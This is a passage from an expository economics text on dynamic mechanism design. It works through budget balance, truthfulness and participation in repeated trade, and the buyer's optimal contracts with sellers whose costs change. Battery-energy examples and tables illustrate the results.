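A low-cost seller supplies more and so spends more in total. Serving a buyer whose value is 0.5 costs the low-cost seller (θ₁ = 1) 0.125 and the high-cost seller (θ₁ = 2) 0.0625, but an honest buyer pays 0.087 in both cases. The buyer therefore buys too much from the low-cost seller and too little from the high-cost one.

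Charging the buyer the seller's actual cost, calculated from the seller's report, makes the buyer honest whatever θ₁ is, but gives the seller a reason to misreport. To balance the budget, the buyer's payment has to go to the seller, who can increase it by claiming a lower cost, since this increases the quantity traded. If the seller reports s, its own AGV payment is 4/(3s), the buyer's payment adds 1/(6s) on average, and its average cost over both rounds is 2θ₁/(3s²). Its profit is highest at s = 8θ₁/9, so a seller with a θ₁ of 1.8 reports 1.6.

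### Paying for changes in expectations

Athey and Segal solve both problems by paying each participant the *change* in the others' expected payoff that its report causes. Before the buyer reports, the seller's expected cost in round 2 is 1/(6θ₁), since the average of θ₂² is 1/3. After the report, it is θ₂²/(2θ₁). The buyer therefore receives

(1/3 − θ₂²)/(2θ₁)

from the seller, or pays the seller if this is negative. With θ₁ = 1, a buyer who reports 0.5 receives 0.04, and one who reports 1 pays 0.33.

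The buyer bears the full effect of its report on the seller's actual cost, so it reports honestly even though it knows θ₁. The seller can make the buyer's incentive payment larger or smaller by misreporting θ₁, but the payment still averages zero because 1/3 − θ₂² does, so the seller has no reason to manipulate it. The seller's own incentive payment is the change that its report causes in the buyer's expected payoff. This equals 4/(3θ₁) minus the average of 4/(3θ₁), which is 0.92.

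The seller would refuse these terms because it would expect to lose between 0.26 and 0.59. If the buyer adds a fixed payment of 0.59, the seller expects to gain between 0 and 0.33, depending on θ₁, and the buyer expects to gain 0.33. The seller would still lose 1/(6θ₁) in round 2 and might leave after round 1, but the buyer can prevent this by holding back that amount until round 2. The terms then achieve efficiency, honesty, a balanced budget and willing participation, which is possible here because only the seller has private information at the start.

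### The balanced team mechanism

The same idea works with any number of participants and rounds. In every round, the mechanism forecasts what the others will earn from now on, before payments, using the previous reports. Participant i's report changes this forecast by an amount γᵢ, calculated before taking the others' new reports into account. Its payment is

pᵢ = γᵢ − (the sum of γⱼ over all other participants j)/(n − 1).

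Each participant receives its own γ and pays an equal share of every other participant's γ, so the payments sum to zero in every round, whatever anyone reports.

Honesty is best for a participant who expects the others to be honest. The forecast of what the others will earn changes when this participant reports and again when the others do. The changes due to the others' honest reports average zero, because the errors of a correct forecast cancel on average. The participant's own γ payments therefore add up, on average, to what the others actually earn minus the first forecast. Together with its own earnings, this gives it the total surplus minus a fixed amount, the same incentive as in the team mechanism. Its share of the others' γ payments averages zero whatever it reports, so that share does not affect this incentive.

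The last step requires independent types, which the unbalanced team mechanism did not. Suppose two neighbouring battery owners, A and B, tend to need their charge at the same time. If A falsely denies a need today, the mechanism will forecast little need for B tomorrow. When B then honestly reports a need, the forecast of everyone else's earnings falls, so B has to pay, and A receives part of the money. A could therefore profit from a forecasting error that it caused. With independent types, the forecast of B's type depends only on B's own earlier reports and on past allocations, neither of which A can misrepresent.

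Participants can safely see all past reports under this mechanism. But each γ averages over the others' *current* types, so someone who knew those types before reporting might gain by lying. The mechanism therefore guarantees Bayesian incentive compatibility after every history, but not within-period ex post incentive compatibility.

### Entry fees

Athey and Segal acknowledge that some participants may prefer to stay out, as under AGV. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can make a single trade efficient, truthful, voluntary and free of subsidy if the buyer and seller both have private information and it is uncertain whether they should trade. Their theorem assumes that values and costs can lie anywhere in overlapping ranges.

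Repeated trade can help balance the budget, because people will pay to enter a relationship they expect to be profitable later. *On budget balance of the dynamic pivot mechanism* (Yoon, 2015) adds a lump-sum fee to the pivot payments. The fee doesn't change incentives, but it cannot exceed what a participant with the worst possible starting type expects to gain.

Suppose a battery refills every night and its owner can sell one unit a day. Each day, the owner's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 8, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be 10 or 4, independently of each other and of other days. They should trade unless the cost is 8 and the value is 4, so the average surplus is 4 a day. Under the pivot payments, the owner and the buyer each gain the whole surplus, so the payments run an average deficit of 4 a day.

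If the owner and buyer meet only once, an owner with a cost of 8 expects to gain 1 and a buyer with a value of 4 expects to gain 2. The fees can therefore raise at most 3, which is 1 less than the expected deficit. If they meet every day and δ is 0.9, each also expects gains worth 36 from tomorrow onwards. The fees can then raise up to 37 + 38 = 75, which is more than the total expected deficit of 40. In this example, fees can cover the deficit whenever δ is at least 0.2.

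But if today's cost and value last forever, the worst types also gain only 1 and 2 on every later day, so the fees can never cover more than three quarters of the deficit, however patient the buyer and seller are.

Yoon proves that fees are enough for patient participants if there are finitely many types, any combination of types can eventually follow any other, and the types do not move in a fixed cycle. The proof also assumes that allocations do not affect how types change, so it covers the battery that refills every night but not one whose charge tomorrow depends on what it sells today.

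Fees also conflict with Bergemann and Välimäki's diverse preferences condition, which allows for participants who will never gain anything from any allocation. If anyone might be such a participant at the start, charging anyone a positive fee risks driving them away.

### How persistent types can be

Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, give an exact condition for one buyer and one seller. Let Y be the discounted gains from efficient trade. Efficient, truthful and voluntary trade without a subsidy is possible if and only if

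lowest E[Y | buyer's first information] + lowest E[Y | seller's first information] ≥ E[Y].

The left side is the most that entry fees can raise, and the right side is the deficit those fees must cover. If the condition fails, the smallest subsidy that covers the shortfall is the difference between the two sides. With n participants, the left side has n terms and the right side is (n − 1)E[Y].

Fees explain why the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary if types vary continuously and affect later types smoothly enough. In that case, all truthful mechanisms with the same allocations give each participant the same expected payoff, apart from a constant, so no other payments could raise more. With finitely many types, as in the example of the battery that refills every night, this *payoff equivalence* can fail, so other payments might succeed where fees do not.

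Suppose values and costs are drawn anew each round from the same range. Someone with the worst type does not trade in the first round but has average prospects afterwards. The condition becomes 2δE[Y] ≥ E[Y], so δ must be at least ½. Athey and Miller (2007) had already found this threshold in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*.

If types persist, participants need to be more patient. Suppose that in each round the buyer's type is redrawn with probability ρ_B and the seller's with probability ρ_S, and otherwise stays the same. Skrzypacz and Toikka show that the condition is then

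√(ρ_B ρ_S) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.11, so if both types are equally persistent, each can last nine rounds on average. If the buyer's type is redrawn every round, the seller's type can last 81 rounds on average.

Trading more often differs from being more patient because it also leaves less time for types to change between trades. A battery owner who sells every five minutes hardly discounts the next sale, but their need for energy will also hardly have changed by then. As the time between trades approaches zero, the condition becomes √(λ_B λ_S) ≥ r, where λ_B and λ_S are the rates at which the types are redrawn and r is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the condition holds if both types are redrawn once a decade on average. Daily changes in battery charge or household demand are therefore unlikely to prevent efficient trade.

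Lasting private information is a more serious obstacle. In another of Skrzypacz and Toikka's examples, values and costs between 0 and 1 are redrawn each round, but each trader privately knows whether its own draws tend to be high or low. If the possible tendencies are strong enough, no discount factor below 1 satisfies the condition. A battery owner, for example, might know from the start that their household uses most of its stored energy in the evening, while the buyer does not know this.

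The condition also fails if there is no worst possible type. With normally distributed values and costs, a trader may start with a type so bad that it expects to gain almost nothing from the relationship for a very long time. If the mechanism must keep every such trader willing to join, it cannot raise money through fees, and efficient trade needs a subsidy equal to all the expected gains from trade. Yet if traders are patient, the mechanism can come arbitrarily close to efficiency without a subsidy by permanently excluding the most extreme starting types. This sacrifices little of the gains from trade and lets the mechanism charge fees to the remaining traders.

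### Staying after the first round

Skrzypacz and Toikka's condition allows either a budget that balances in every round or participants who are willing to stay in every round, but it does not ensure both. Payments can balance each round if participants commit at the start. Alternatively, participants can be free to leave if a third party covers temporary deficits and breaks even on average. This second option also provides within-period ex post truthfulness.

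If everyone knows which round is the last, no mechanism can generally both balance the budget and keep sellers willing to take part. With no money carried over and no future gains to reward anyone with, the last round is a single trade, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it.

An intermediary that supplies money when payments do not balance may also be free to leave. Lamba (2022) studies this case in *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade*. The intermediary's participation constraint requires that, in every round, it expects at least to break even from then on. This is stricter than requiring it to break even on average from the start, which would let early profits make up for later losses that the intermediary would prefer to avoid by leaving.

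If a relationship has no last round, the prospect of future gains can replace both the lender and the commitment. Athey and Segal show that patient participants can run the balanced mechanism without an outside enforcer if cooperation ends once anyone is caught breaking the rules. They assume that there are finitely many types and that the process is *ergodic* under the efficient plan, meaning that the long-run frequency of each type does not depend on where the process started.

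Under these assumptions, participants' current private information affects earnings mainly over the next few rounds, so the payments stay bounded as participants become more patient, while the value of continued cooperation keeps growing. Suppose a participant gains 1 per round from cooperating and owes 20 now. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, its future gains are worth 9, so it would rather leave than pay. At δ = 0.99, they are worth 99, so it pays.

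A battery that recharges can qualify, even if its charge depends on what it sells. Yoon points out that Athey and Segal impose their assumption on the types that result from the efficient plan, so allocations may affect those types. The owner's needs must also keep changing, and cooperation must be worth something in the long run. A battery that only drains eventually settles into one state, but it is then empty, so its owner has nothing left to sell and no reason to pay what they owe. Real batteries also wear out eventually, but if nobody knows when, the risk has much the same effect as a lower discount factor.

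Private information about when a trader becomes available can bring back the deficit. In *Ready to trade?* (Garrett, 2023), a buyer and a seller each become ready at a random time that only they know, and neither can sign a contract before then. A trader who is ready can pretend not to be and join later on the terms meant for newcomers. The mechanism must make joining at once at least as attractive as waiting, but the later terms must also be good enough to discourage further delay. The rents needed to prevent delay therefore accumulate backwards from the distant future to the first round.

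Garrett shows that, under weak conditions, efficient trade always requires a subsidy, and that the smallest possible subsidy is the same as for a series of separate single-round mechanisms. If buyers' values and sellers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest subsidy is 1/6 for each round in which both a buyer and a seller are present, however patient they are. The result does not apply if traders can sign up before they have private information, so a buyer of stored energy could benefit from enrolling households before they install their batteries.

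### Scaling the charges

Ma and Kumar look for a way to avoid a deficit while keeping honesty a dominant strategy. They start with a single round. Let F be the total surplus and Hᵢ the surplus the others could achieve without participant i. Under VCG, participant i receives a surplus of F − Hᵢ, its marginal contribution. Ma and Kumar multiply Hᵢ by a constant c, so participant i receives F − cHᵢ instead, and honesty remains a dominant strategy.

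For n participants, there is no deficit if c is at least (n − 1)F divided by the sum of all the Hᵢ. Everyone is willing to take part if c is no more than F/H_max, where H_max is the largest of the Hᵢ. Both are possible if

(n − 1)H_max ≤ the sum of all the Hᵢ.

Ma and Kumar call this *market power balance*. It fails when the others can do almost as well without one participant, because that participant then gains too little to pay a higher charge.

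In an example with two suppliers and two consumers, all with quadratic payoffs, the total surplus is 2.79. Any c between 1.13 and 1.19 balances the budget and keeps all four willing to take part. The table shows each party's gain under ordinary VCG and with c = 1.15.

| | Ordinary VCG (c = 1) | c = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Supplier 2 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Consumer 3 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
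| Consumer 4 | 1.56 | 1.37 |
| Operator | −0.95 | 0.17 |

If supplier 2's cost coefficient rises from 1.2 to 2.0, no value of c meets both conditions. Avoiding a deficit requires c to be at least 1.130, but supplier 2 will stay only if c is at most 1.126.

The operator must choose c without using the reports, since a participant who could influence c might lie to lower it. But the right range for c depends on the costs and values that participants are supposed to report. Ma and Kumar suggest that an operator could learn the range from experience, but recognise that participants might then change their behaviour to influence it. Scaling therefore does not overcome the general impossibility of combining all four properties, but it works when the operator already knows enough about the market to rule out the troublesome cases.

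Ma and Kumar also extend scaling to their linear systems with random shocks. Their theorem for these systems requires the expected surplus to be positive, but no payoff in that model is positive, so the theorem's conditions cannot be met as stated. The single-round example is better evidence for the method. Ma and Kumar also find that, under market power balance, c approaches 1 as the number of participants grows, and the payments approach those at an ordinary market price. Those market-price payments sum to zero when the only constraint is that supply equals demand.

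### Which properties can be combined

Every combination in this table is efficient and assumes private values. All but the last also assume independent types.

| Truthfulness | Budget | Willingness to take part | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-period ex post | May need a subsidy | After every history | None (pivot mechanism) |
| Bayesian after every history | Balances every round | Not guaranteed | None (balanced team mechanism) |
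| Bayesian after every history | Balances every round | At the start | Worst starting types expect enough future gains |
| Within-period ex post | Balances on average | After every history | The same, with entry fees and a lender |
| Bayesian after every history | Balances every round | In every round | No last round, patient participants, ergodic types and lasting gains |
| Dominant strategy, single round | No deficit | Yes | Market power balance and a suitable c known in advance |

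Athey and Miller prove that repeated trade cannot be efficient if the mechanism must satisfy within-period ex post truthfulness and balance the budget every round, even when types are drawn anew each round. For a wide range of distributions, the traders can do no better than a posted price, at which they trade only if both agree. If values and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a price of ½ achieves three quarters of the possible gains from trade.

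## What the buyer gives up to sellers who know more

Under pivot payments, each seller keeps its whole marginal contribution. A buyer who cares about its budget can pay less only by turning down some purchases that are worth more than they cost. Suppose from now on that the buyer maximises the value of what it buys minus what it pays. It makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can commit to the terms, and each seller knows its first cost when it decides whether to accept.

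Most papers on this problem describe a monopolist selling to a customer whose tastes change. Their results also apply to a buyer facing a seller whose costs change, if low costs replace high valuations. The examples below make that substitution.

### A single purchase

Suppose a unit is worth 1 to the buyer, and the only seller's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They should always trade, but the buyer can guarantee a trade only by offering 1, which leaves it with no gain. If the buyer offers a price of p, it buys with probability p and gains p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. At that price, a seller whose cost is 0.6 doesn't sell, although a trade would have created a gain of 0.4.

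Roger Myerson put this calculation in a general form in 1981. Let F(θ) be the probability that the seller's cost is at most θ, and f(θ) the density at θ. To buy from sellers with slightly higher costs, the buyer must also pay more to every seller whose cost is lower. Buying from a seller with cost θ therefore costs the buyer, in effect,

θ + F(θ)/f(θ),

which economists call the *virtual cost*. The second term reflects the *information rent*, the profit a seller keeps because it knows something the buyer does not. In the example the virtual cost is 2θ, and it is below 1 when θ is below 0.5.

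### How profit falls with the first cost

Over several rounds, what a seller knows at the start matters only as far as it affects later costs. The *impulse response* measures how much a small change in today's type changes a later type. Suppose that

θₜ = γθₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and the shocks εₜ are independent of one another and of θ₀. Only the seller sees them. If the first cost had been 0.1 higher and the shocks the same, the cost in round t would have been 0.1γᵗ higher, so the impulse response of θₜ to θ₀ is γᵗ.

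Pavan, Segal and Toikka use impulse responses to calculate how much profit a truthful mechanism must leave each type of seller. Let V(θ₀) be an honest seller's expected profit and xₜ the quantity it sells in round t.

1. A seller with first cost θ₀ could claim θ₀ + h and then add γᵗh to its true cost in each later round t. Its reports would match those of an honest seller who started at θ₀ + h and had the same shocks.
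2. It would sell the same quantities for the same payments as that seller, but each unit would cost it γᵗh less. Honesty is best only if V(θ₀) exceeds V(θ₀ + h) by at least this saving.
3. The seller who started at θ₀ + h could imitate the one who started at θ₀ in the same way, which limits how far apart their profits can be.
4. As h shrinks, the two limits meet.

With Iₜ for the impulse response in general, the result is the *envelope formula*:

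V′(θ₀) = − E[ Σ δᵗ Iₜ xₜ | θ₀ ].

A seller's expected profit falls as its first cost rises, at a rate equal to the sum of the discounted quantities it sells, each multiplied by its impulse response. A seller imitating one with a different first cost has to adjust its later reports too. For example, if costs never changed and the buyer dealt only with sellers whose reports matched across rounds, a seller who lied slightly in round 0 and told the truth in round 1 would lose the whole contract.

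For other Markov processes, the impulse response compares sellers who have different first costs but the same luck, meaning that their next costs fall at the same percentile of what each could have expected. Over one round it is

I₁ = − [∂F₁(θ₁ | θ₀)/∂θ₀] / f₁(θ₁ | θ₀),

where F₁ and f₁ are the distribution and density of the next cost. If allocations do not affect how costs change, multiplying these one-round figures together gives the response over several rounds.

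Adding up the slopes from θ₀ to the highest possible cost, θ̄, gives the seller's profit:

V(θ₀) = V(θ̄) + ∫ from θ₀ to θ̄ of E[ Σ δᵗ Iₜ xₜ | s ] ds.

Apart from the constant V(θ̄), only the purchases matter here, which is why the payoff equivalence described earlier holds. The buyer can set V(θ̄) to zero, so that the highest-cost seller just breaks even. After that, it can save money on average only by changing what it buys, not by rearranging the payments.

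With a single seller, Pavan, Segal and Toikka prove the stronger result that any two truthful auctions with the same allocation rule give the seller the same total discounted payment for practically every sequence of costs, apart from one constant. They assume independent types throughout. If types were correlated, the buyer could check one seller's report against another's, and payoff equivalence would generally fail.

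### The virtual cost in later rounds

A steeper slope at some cost s raises the profit of every seller whose first cost is below s, and the share of such sellers is F(s). If the highest-cost seller breaks even, the average information rent is therefore

E[ F(θ₀)/f(θ₀) × Σ δᵗ Iₜ xₜ ].

The buyer also has to cover the seller's actual costs. A unit bought in round t thus has a virtual cost of θₜ + Iₜ F(θ₀)/f(θ₀), which for the process above is

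θₜ + γᵗ F(θ₀)/f(θ₀).

Suppose a unit is worth 1 in each round, θ₀ is uniform on [0, 1] and γ = 0.5. Here is one possible history of a seller who starts with a cost of 0.6.

| Round | Actual cost | Added for rent | Virtual cost | Does the buyer buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | No |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 | No |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | Yes |

All three trades were worth making, but the buyer refuses the cheapest and accepts the most expensive because a seller's first cost predicts its later costs less and less well. Buying in round 0 from sellers with a cost of 0.6 would leave more profit to all the sellers with lower costs, who could imitate them. By round 2, that imitation is worth only a quarter as much.

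The buyer can offer a price of 1 − γᵗθ₀ in each later round t and let the seller decide whether to sell, so it doesn't need to ask for every cost. If γ = 0.5, a seller whose first cost θ₀ is 0.6 would get offers of 0.7, 0.85 and then 0.925. The buyer charges a fee at the start so that sellers don't understate their first cost to get higher prices.

This example has only rounds 0 and 1, with no discounting and with shocks spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so costs stay between 0 and 1. The buyer buys nothing in round 0 from sellers whose first cost is above 0.5. The table shows some of the contracts it would offer them and what each is worth to a seller whose first cost is 0.6.

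| First cost reported | Fee | Price in round 1 | Expected profit if the true first cost is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.101 | 0.725 | 0.079 |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.700 | 0.080 |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.650 | 0.078 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.600 | 0.070 |

The honest choice is best by a small margin. A seller who has paid the fee also has no reason to leave before round 1. Pavan, Segal and Toikka point out that a buyer can generally keep sellers from quitting by collecting a large enough bond at the start and returning it later.

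Buying in both rounds regardless of cost would create more surplus, but the buyer would have to pay every seller enough to cover the expected costs of a seller whose cost starts at 1.

| Average over the two rounds | Always buy | Buy only when the virtual cost is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total surplus | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Seller's profit | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Buyer's gain | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Giving up trades worth 0.19 therefore more than doubles the buyer's gain. Most of this improvement does not require a long-term contract. The buyer would gain 0.52 by posting the best separate price for each round, 0.5 and then about 0.59.

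### Why later information may earn no rent

Work on this problem began with Baron and Besanko (1984). In *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, they studied a regulated firm whose costs change in ways only the firm observes. They found that the best pricing policy depends on an "informativeness measure", which is the impulse response for two periods. Pavan, Segal and Toikka prefer the term "impulse response" because the measure doesn't always match how informative the first cost is about the second. If the second cost is the first plus some noise, more noise makes the first cost less informative, but the impulse response is still 1.

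If costs never change, the best long-term contract repeats the best single-round contract, and the same trades are lost every round. Laffont and Tirole (1988) explain that if the seller instead draws an independent cost each round, all the inefficiency occurs in the first round, because when the seller signs the contract, it knows essentially no more than the buyer about its later costs.

The seller will learn its later costs before the buyer does, but it cannot expect to profit from this because it signs the contract before learning them. Suppose its cost in round 1 will be a fresh uniform draw between 0 and 1. The buyer can promise to pay 1 for the unit, which is its full value to the buyer. The seller expects to make 0.5 from this promise, whatever its cost in round 0, so the buyer can charge 0.5 for it in advance. The trade always takes place, and the buyer keeps the whole expected gain.

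The same logic applies to the shocks when costs persist. Péter Eső and Balázs Szentes made the point in a 2007 paper on auctions in which the seller can let bidders learn more about the object's value. Battaglini and Lamba (2019), in *Optimal dynamic contracting*, summarise the result as bidders earning no rent from the extra information. In procurement, the buyer pays as much for a given set of quantities when the shocks are private as it would if it could observe them. Pavan, Segal and Toikka add that a buyer who saw the shocks could enforce some purchasing rules that would otherwise tempt sellers to lie. The buyer therefore loses nothing from the shocks being private only if its preferred rule is not one of these.

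The argument also relies on sellers being willing to pay now for uncertain profits later, which a household with a battery might not be. Garrett and Pavan (2015) study a manager whose ability changes over time and who dislikes risk. Distortions shrink on average over the manager's tenure when risk aversion and the persistence of ability are both low, but grow when both are high enough.

With several sellers, first reports act as handicaps. Suppose two sellers' costs follow random walks (γ = 1) that started at 0.2 and 0.6 and are now at 0.5 and 0.3. Their virtual costs are 0.7 and 0.9, so the buyer chooses the first seller although the second has the lower cost. Eső and Szentes found handicaps like these in the sale of a single object, and Pavan, Segal and Toikka found them in repeated auctions where a bidder's value changes only when that bidder wins. In the repeated auctions, the auctioneer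 can use first reports to set the handicaps and then run an efficient mechanism, such as the pivot mechanism, as if the handicaps were real costs.

### When the lost trades fade

When costs follow θₜ = γθₜ₋₁ + εₜ, γ determines how long the buyer keeps turning down worthwhile trades. At γ = 0 the buyer does so only in round 0. At γ = 1 the amount the buyer adds to the seller's cost when deciding whether to trade never shrinks. For values in between, it shrinks every round but never reaches zero. David Besanko studied this process over an infinite horizon in 1985 and found that the quantity in each period depends only on the seller's first and current types, and stays below the efficient level after every finite history.

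Battaglini, in *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers* (2005), reached a different conclusion for a customer whose valuation can only be high or low. Once the customer has had a high valuation, supply is efficient from then on. If the valuation stays low, supply still approaches the efficient level over time.

*Supplement to "Dynamic Mechanism Design"* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014) explains the difference using impulse responses, which measure how a seller's first cost affects its later costs. Suppose a seller's cost is either low or high and stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9. In each round, a random number between 0 and 1 determines whether the cost changes. A low-cost seller keeps its low cost if the number is above 0.1, and a high-cost seller switches to low if the number is above 0.9. A seller that has just switched from high to low must have drawn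 a number above 0.9, so its cost would be low now even if its last cost had been low. Its first cost therefore no longer affects its current or later costs, the impulse response is zero, and the buyer has no reason to distort later purchases.

A seller with a high cost keeps it in the next round if it draws a number below 0.9. If that number is between 0.1 and 0.9, the seller would now have a low cost had its last cost been low. The impulse response is therefore 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each further round at high cost multiplies the distortion by that amount. After ten such rounds, 31 per cent of the distortion remains. If costs never change, the factor is 1 and the distortion is permanent.

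Battaglini's result matters less as the number of possible types grows. Pavan and colleagues note that histories leading to fully efficient supply then become rare, and the outcome gets closer to Besanko's.

Distortions do not always fade steadily. Suppose a seller's cost is θ this round and φ(θ) plus a shock next round, where φ is increasing. In the next round, the amount added to the seller's cost for rent is multiplied by φ′(θ), the slope of φ at the current cost. If the slope is 1.2, that amount grows by a fifth, and the buyer may reject a trade it would have accepted a round earlier.

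The size of the distortion can also depend on the current cost. In an example from Pavan, Segal and Toikka, types (here, costs) always lie between 0 and 1, and the impulse response for a seller whose first cost was 0.5 is 2θ₁(1 − θ₁), where θ₁ is the current cost. If the first cost is uniformly distributed, the distortion adds 0.25 to a current cost of 0.5 but only 0.09 to a cost of 0.9. It adds nothing at 0 or 1, because the luckiest draw gives a cost of 0 and the unluckiest a cost of 1 wherever the seller started.

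In all these cases the buyer buys too little. Courty and Li (2000), in *Sequential Screening*, showed that the opposite can also happen. In their model, customers sign before they know how much they will value a good, and the seller offers contracts with different refunds. The 1998 version of their paper describes an airline with two kinds of customer in equal numbers. Leisure travellers value a ticket at $600. Business travellers will value it at $1,000 or at nothing, with equal probability. If the airline waits until everyone knows their valuation, its best price is $600, which brings in $450 per potential customer. If it sells in advance, it can offer a $600 ticket with no refund and a $1,000 ticket with a full refund. Business travellers choose the refundable one, and average revenue rises to $550. (Courty and Li put the increase at a third, but on these figures it is 22 per cent.)

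When customers differ mainly in how uncertain they are, the airline may want those with little uncertainty to travel too often. A refund smaller than the cost of the seat makes them fly even when the trip is worth less than that cost. This does them little harm, because they rarely change their minds, but it makes their contract unattractive to customers who value flexibility. A buyer of stored energy could similarly require owners with predictable needs to deliver even when delivery costs more than the energy is worth, so that owners with unpredictable needs do not choose the same contract.

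### Checking for larger lies

The envelope formula must hold for honesty to be a seller's best choice, but it comes from comparing neighbouring types, so a seller might still gain from a large lie. Pavan, Segal and Toikka test for this with a condition called *integral monotonicity*.

Let Q(r, r̂) be the expected discounted quantity, weighted by impulse responses, that a seller with cost r will sell if it reports r̂ now and is honest later. A seller whose cost is θ earns V(θ̂) + ∫ Q(r, r) dr by being honest, with the integral running from θ to θ̂. If it reports θ̂, it earns V(θ̂) + ∫ Q(r, θ̂) dr over the same range. Honesty is therefore at least as good when

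∫ from θ to θ̂ of [ Q(r, r) − Q(r, θ̂) ] dr ≥ 0.

Pavan, Segal and Toikka prove that, for Markov types and under some technical conditions, some payments make honesty best after every history if and only if this condition holds for every true type and report in every round. In the contracts shown earlier, Q(r, r) is 1 − r and Q(r, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.5r. The integral of their difference from 0.6 to 0.8 is 0.01, which is what a seller with a cost of 0.6 would lose by claiming 0.8.

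In a single round, the test for truthfulness only requires that sellers who report higher costs sell less. Over several rounds, one report can raise sales in some rounds and lower them in others, so the test weights each round's expected sales by the impulse response and requires the weighted total to rise when the reported cost falls. Suppose the impulse response is 1 now and 0.5 next round, and a lower reported cost raises expected sales from 0.4 to 0.6 now but cuts them from 0.8 to 0.5 next round. Total sales fall from 1.2 to 1.1, but the weighted total rises from 0.8 to 0.85, as the test requires.

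Checking the integral for every pair of types is laborious, so Pavan, Segal and Toikka also give four conditions that are stricter but easier to check. The table states them for a seller's costs, from the strictest to the most general.

| Condition | What must happen | Restriction on how types change |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | A higher reported cost lowers sales in every round | Allocations have no effect, and a higher cost now makes higher costs later more likely |
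| Ex post monotonicity | A higher reported cost lowers the weighted total for every sequence of types | Allocations have no effect |
| Average monotonicity | A higher reported cost lowers the expected weighted total | None |
| Single crossing | The expected weighted total is no higher than under honesty if the seller overstates its cost, and no lower if it understates it | None |

The example with γ = 0.5 passes the strictest test, but the repeated auctions with learning pass only the one based on averages. A bidder who bids more wins sooner, but may then learn that the object is worth little to it and win less often afterwards. On average, it still gets the object earlier.

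### Where the first-order approach fails

Economists usually look for the buyer's best mechanism with the *first-order approach*. They use only the envelope formula and the requirement that the highest-cost seller breaks even, then check whether the solution rules out larger lies. All the solved cases described so far pass this check, which may make the approach seem more reliable than it is.

The first-order solution can give sellers a reason to lie when their costs usually stay the same but occasionally change completely. Suppose a seller's cost is 0.6 in round 0. In round 1 it stays at 0.6 with probability 0.9, and otherwise the seller draws a new cost between 0 and 1. The impulse response is 1 if the cost has not changed and 0 if it has, so the virtual cost in round 1 is 1.2 at a cost of 0.6 but only 0.7 at a cost of 0.7. The first-order solution would have the buyer refuse the seller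 if its cost is still 0.6 and buy if its cost has risen to 0.7, so a seller whose cost is still 0.6 would claim that it had risen. If the buyer paid the seller enough for staying out to prevent that lie, a seller whose cost really had risen would claim that it hadn't.

Battaglini and Lamba prove that the first-order approach normally fails. With more than two types, it fails for almost every transition law once the parties deal with each other often enough. It also fails when a long horizon, patience and very persistent types are combined. When dealings are frequent, a seller who moves to a neighbouring type and then returns faces a different distortion from one who never left, in all but special cases. The ratio of the first distortion to the second is the same whichever of the two types the seller started from. If the detour makes the distortion smaller, a seller who spent a round at the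 higher cost before returning to the lower one sells more than a seller whose cost stayed low. If it makes the distortion larger, a seller who spent a round at the lower cost before returning to the higher one sells less than a seller whose cost stayed high. In both cases the seller whose past cost was higher sells more, and some seller can gain by lying once later rounds matter enough.

An example with three possible costs shows how much a seller can gain by lying. A seller's cost per unit is 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely at first. In each later round, it stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to either of the other two with equal probability. A quantity x is worth 10x − ½x² to the buyer, there are three rounds, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. In the first-order solution, a seller whose cost is 2 in all three rounds sells 7.11 units in the last round, while one whose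 costs are 2, 3 and 2 sells 8, the efficient amount. If a seller truthfully reports 2 in round 0 and its cost falls to 1 in round 1, it expects to earn 24.8 from then on by being honest, but 25.5 by claiming that its cost has risen to 3. The lie is profitable because the seller can later benefit from the larger quantity that the buyer purchases from sellers with that record.

The solution can fail even when types are less persistent than this. In Battaglini and Lamba's version with ten periods and a discount factor of about 0.9 per period, it already fails when a type has about a 0.64 probability of lasting to the next period.

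When the first-order approach fails, the buyer's best contract is hard to find. As a practical substitute, Battaglini and Lamba suggest considering only contracts under which a seller with a worse cost history never sells more. Such contracts always pass the test for larger lies. They can earn the buyer less than the best contract would, but in the cases Battaglini and Lamba computed, the loss was at most 6 per cent of the best possible profit. The loss shrinks to zero as the parties become very patient or types very persistent. In their work on managers, Garrett and Pavan avoid the first-order approach. They take a contract that satisfies all the constraints and study how small changes to it would affect its value.

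### When purchases drain the battery

We have assumed so far that the buyer's purchases don't raise the seller's later costs, but they can, for example by draining a battery. Whether this also changes the buyer's rent problem depends on how the cost rises.

If each sale added 0.3 to the owner's next cost, whatever the starting cost, the buyer would have to count that increase as a real cost of buying now. The impulse response would be the same as before, because a difference of 0.1 between two owners' first costs would have the same effect later whether or not they sold. Likewise, in Pavan, Segal and Toikka's repeated auctions, a bidder's value changes only when it wins, but the size of the change does not depend on its current value, so the impulse response is always 1.

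A battery may well behave differently, because a full one can meet some of its owner's needs on a day of high demand at home, while an empty one can't. Suppose that half of the owner's first-round cost carries over to the next round if the owner holds the charge, but all of it carries over if the owner sells. A random shock between 0 and 0.2 is added in both cases. The impulse response is then 0.5 after holding and 1 after selling, so the buyer's purchase makes the owner's private information more valuable.

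This example has two rounds without discounting, and a unit is worth 1 to the buyer in each. The seller's first cost is drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and turns out to be 0.36. The table gives averages over the shock.

| | Buy in both rounds | Buy only in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual costs | 0.36 + 0.46 | 0.28 |
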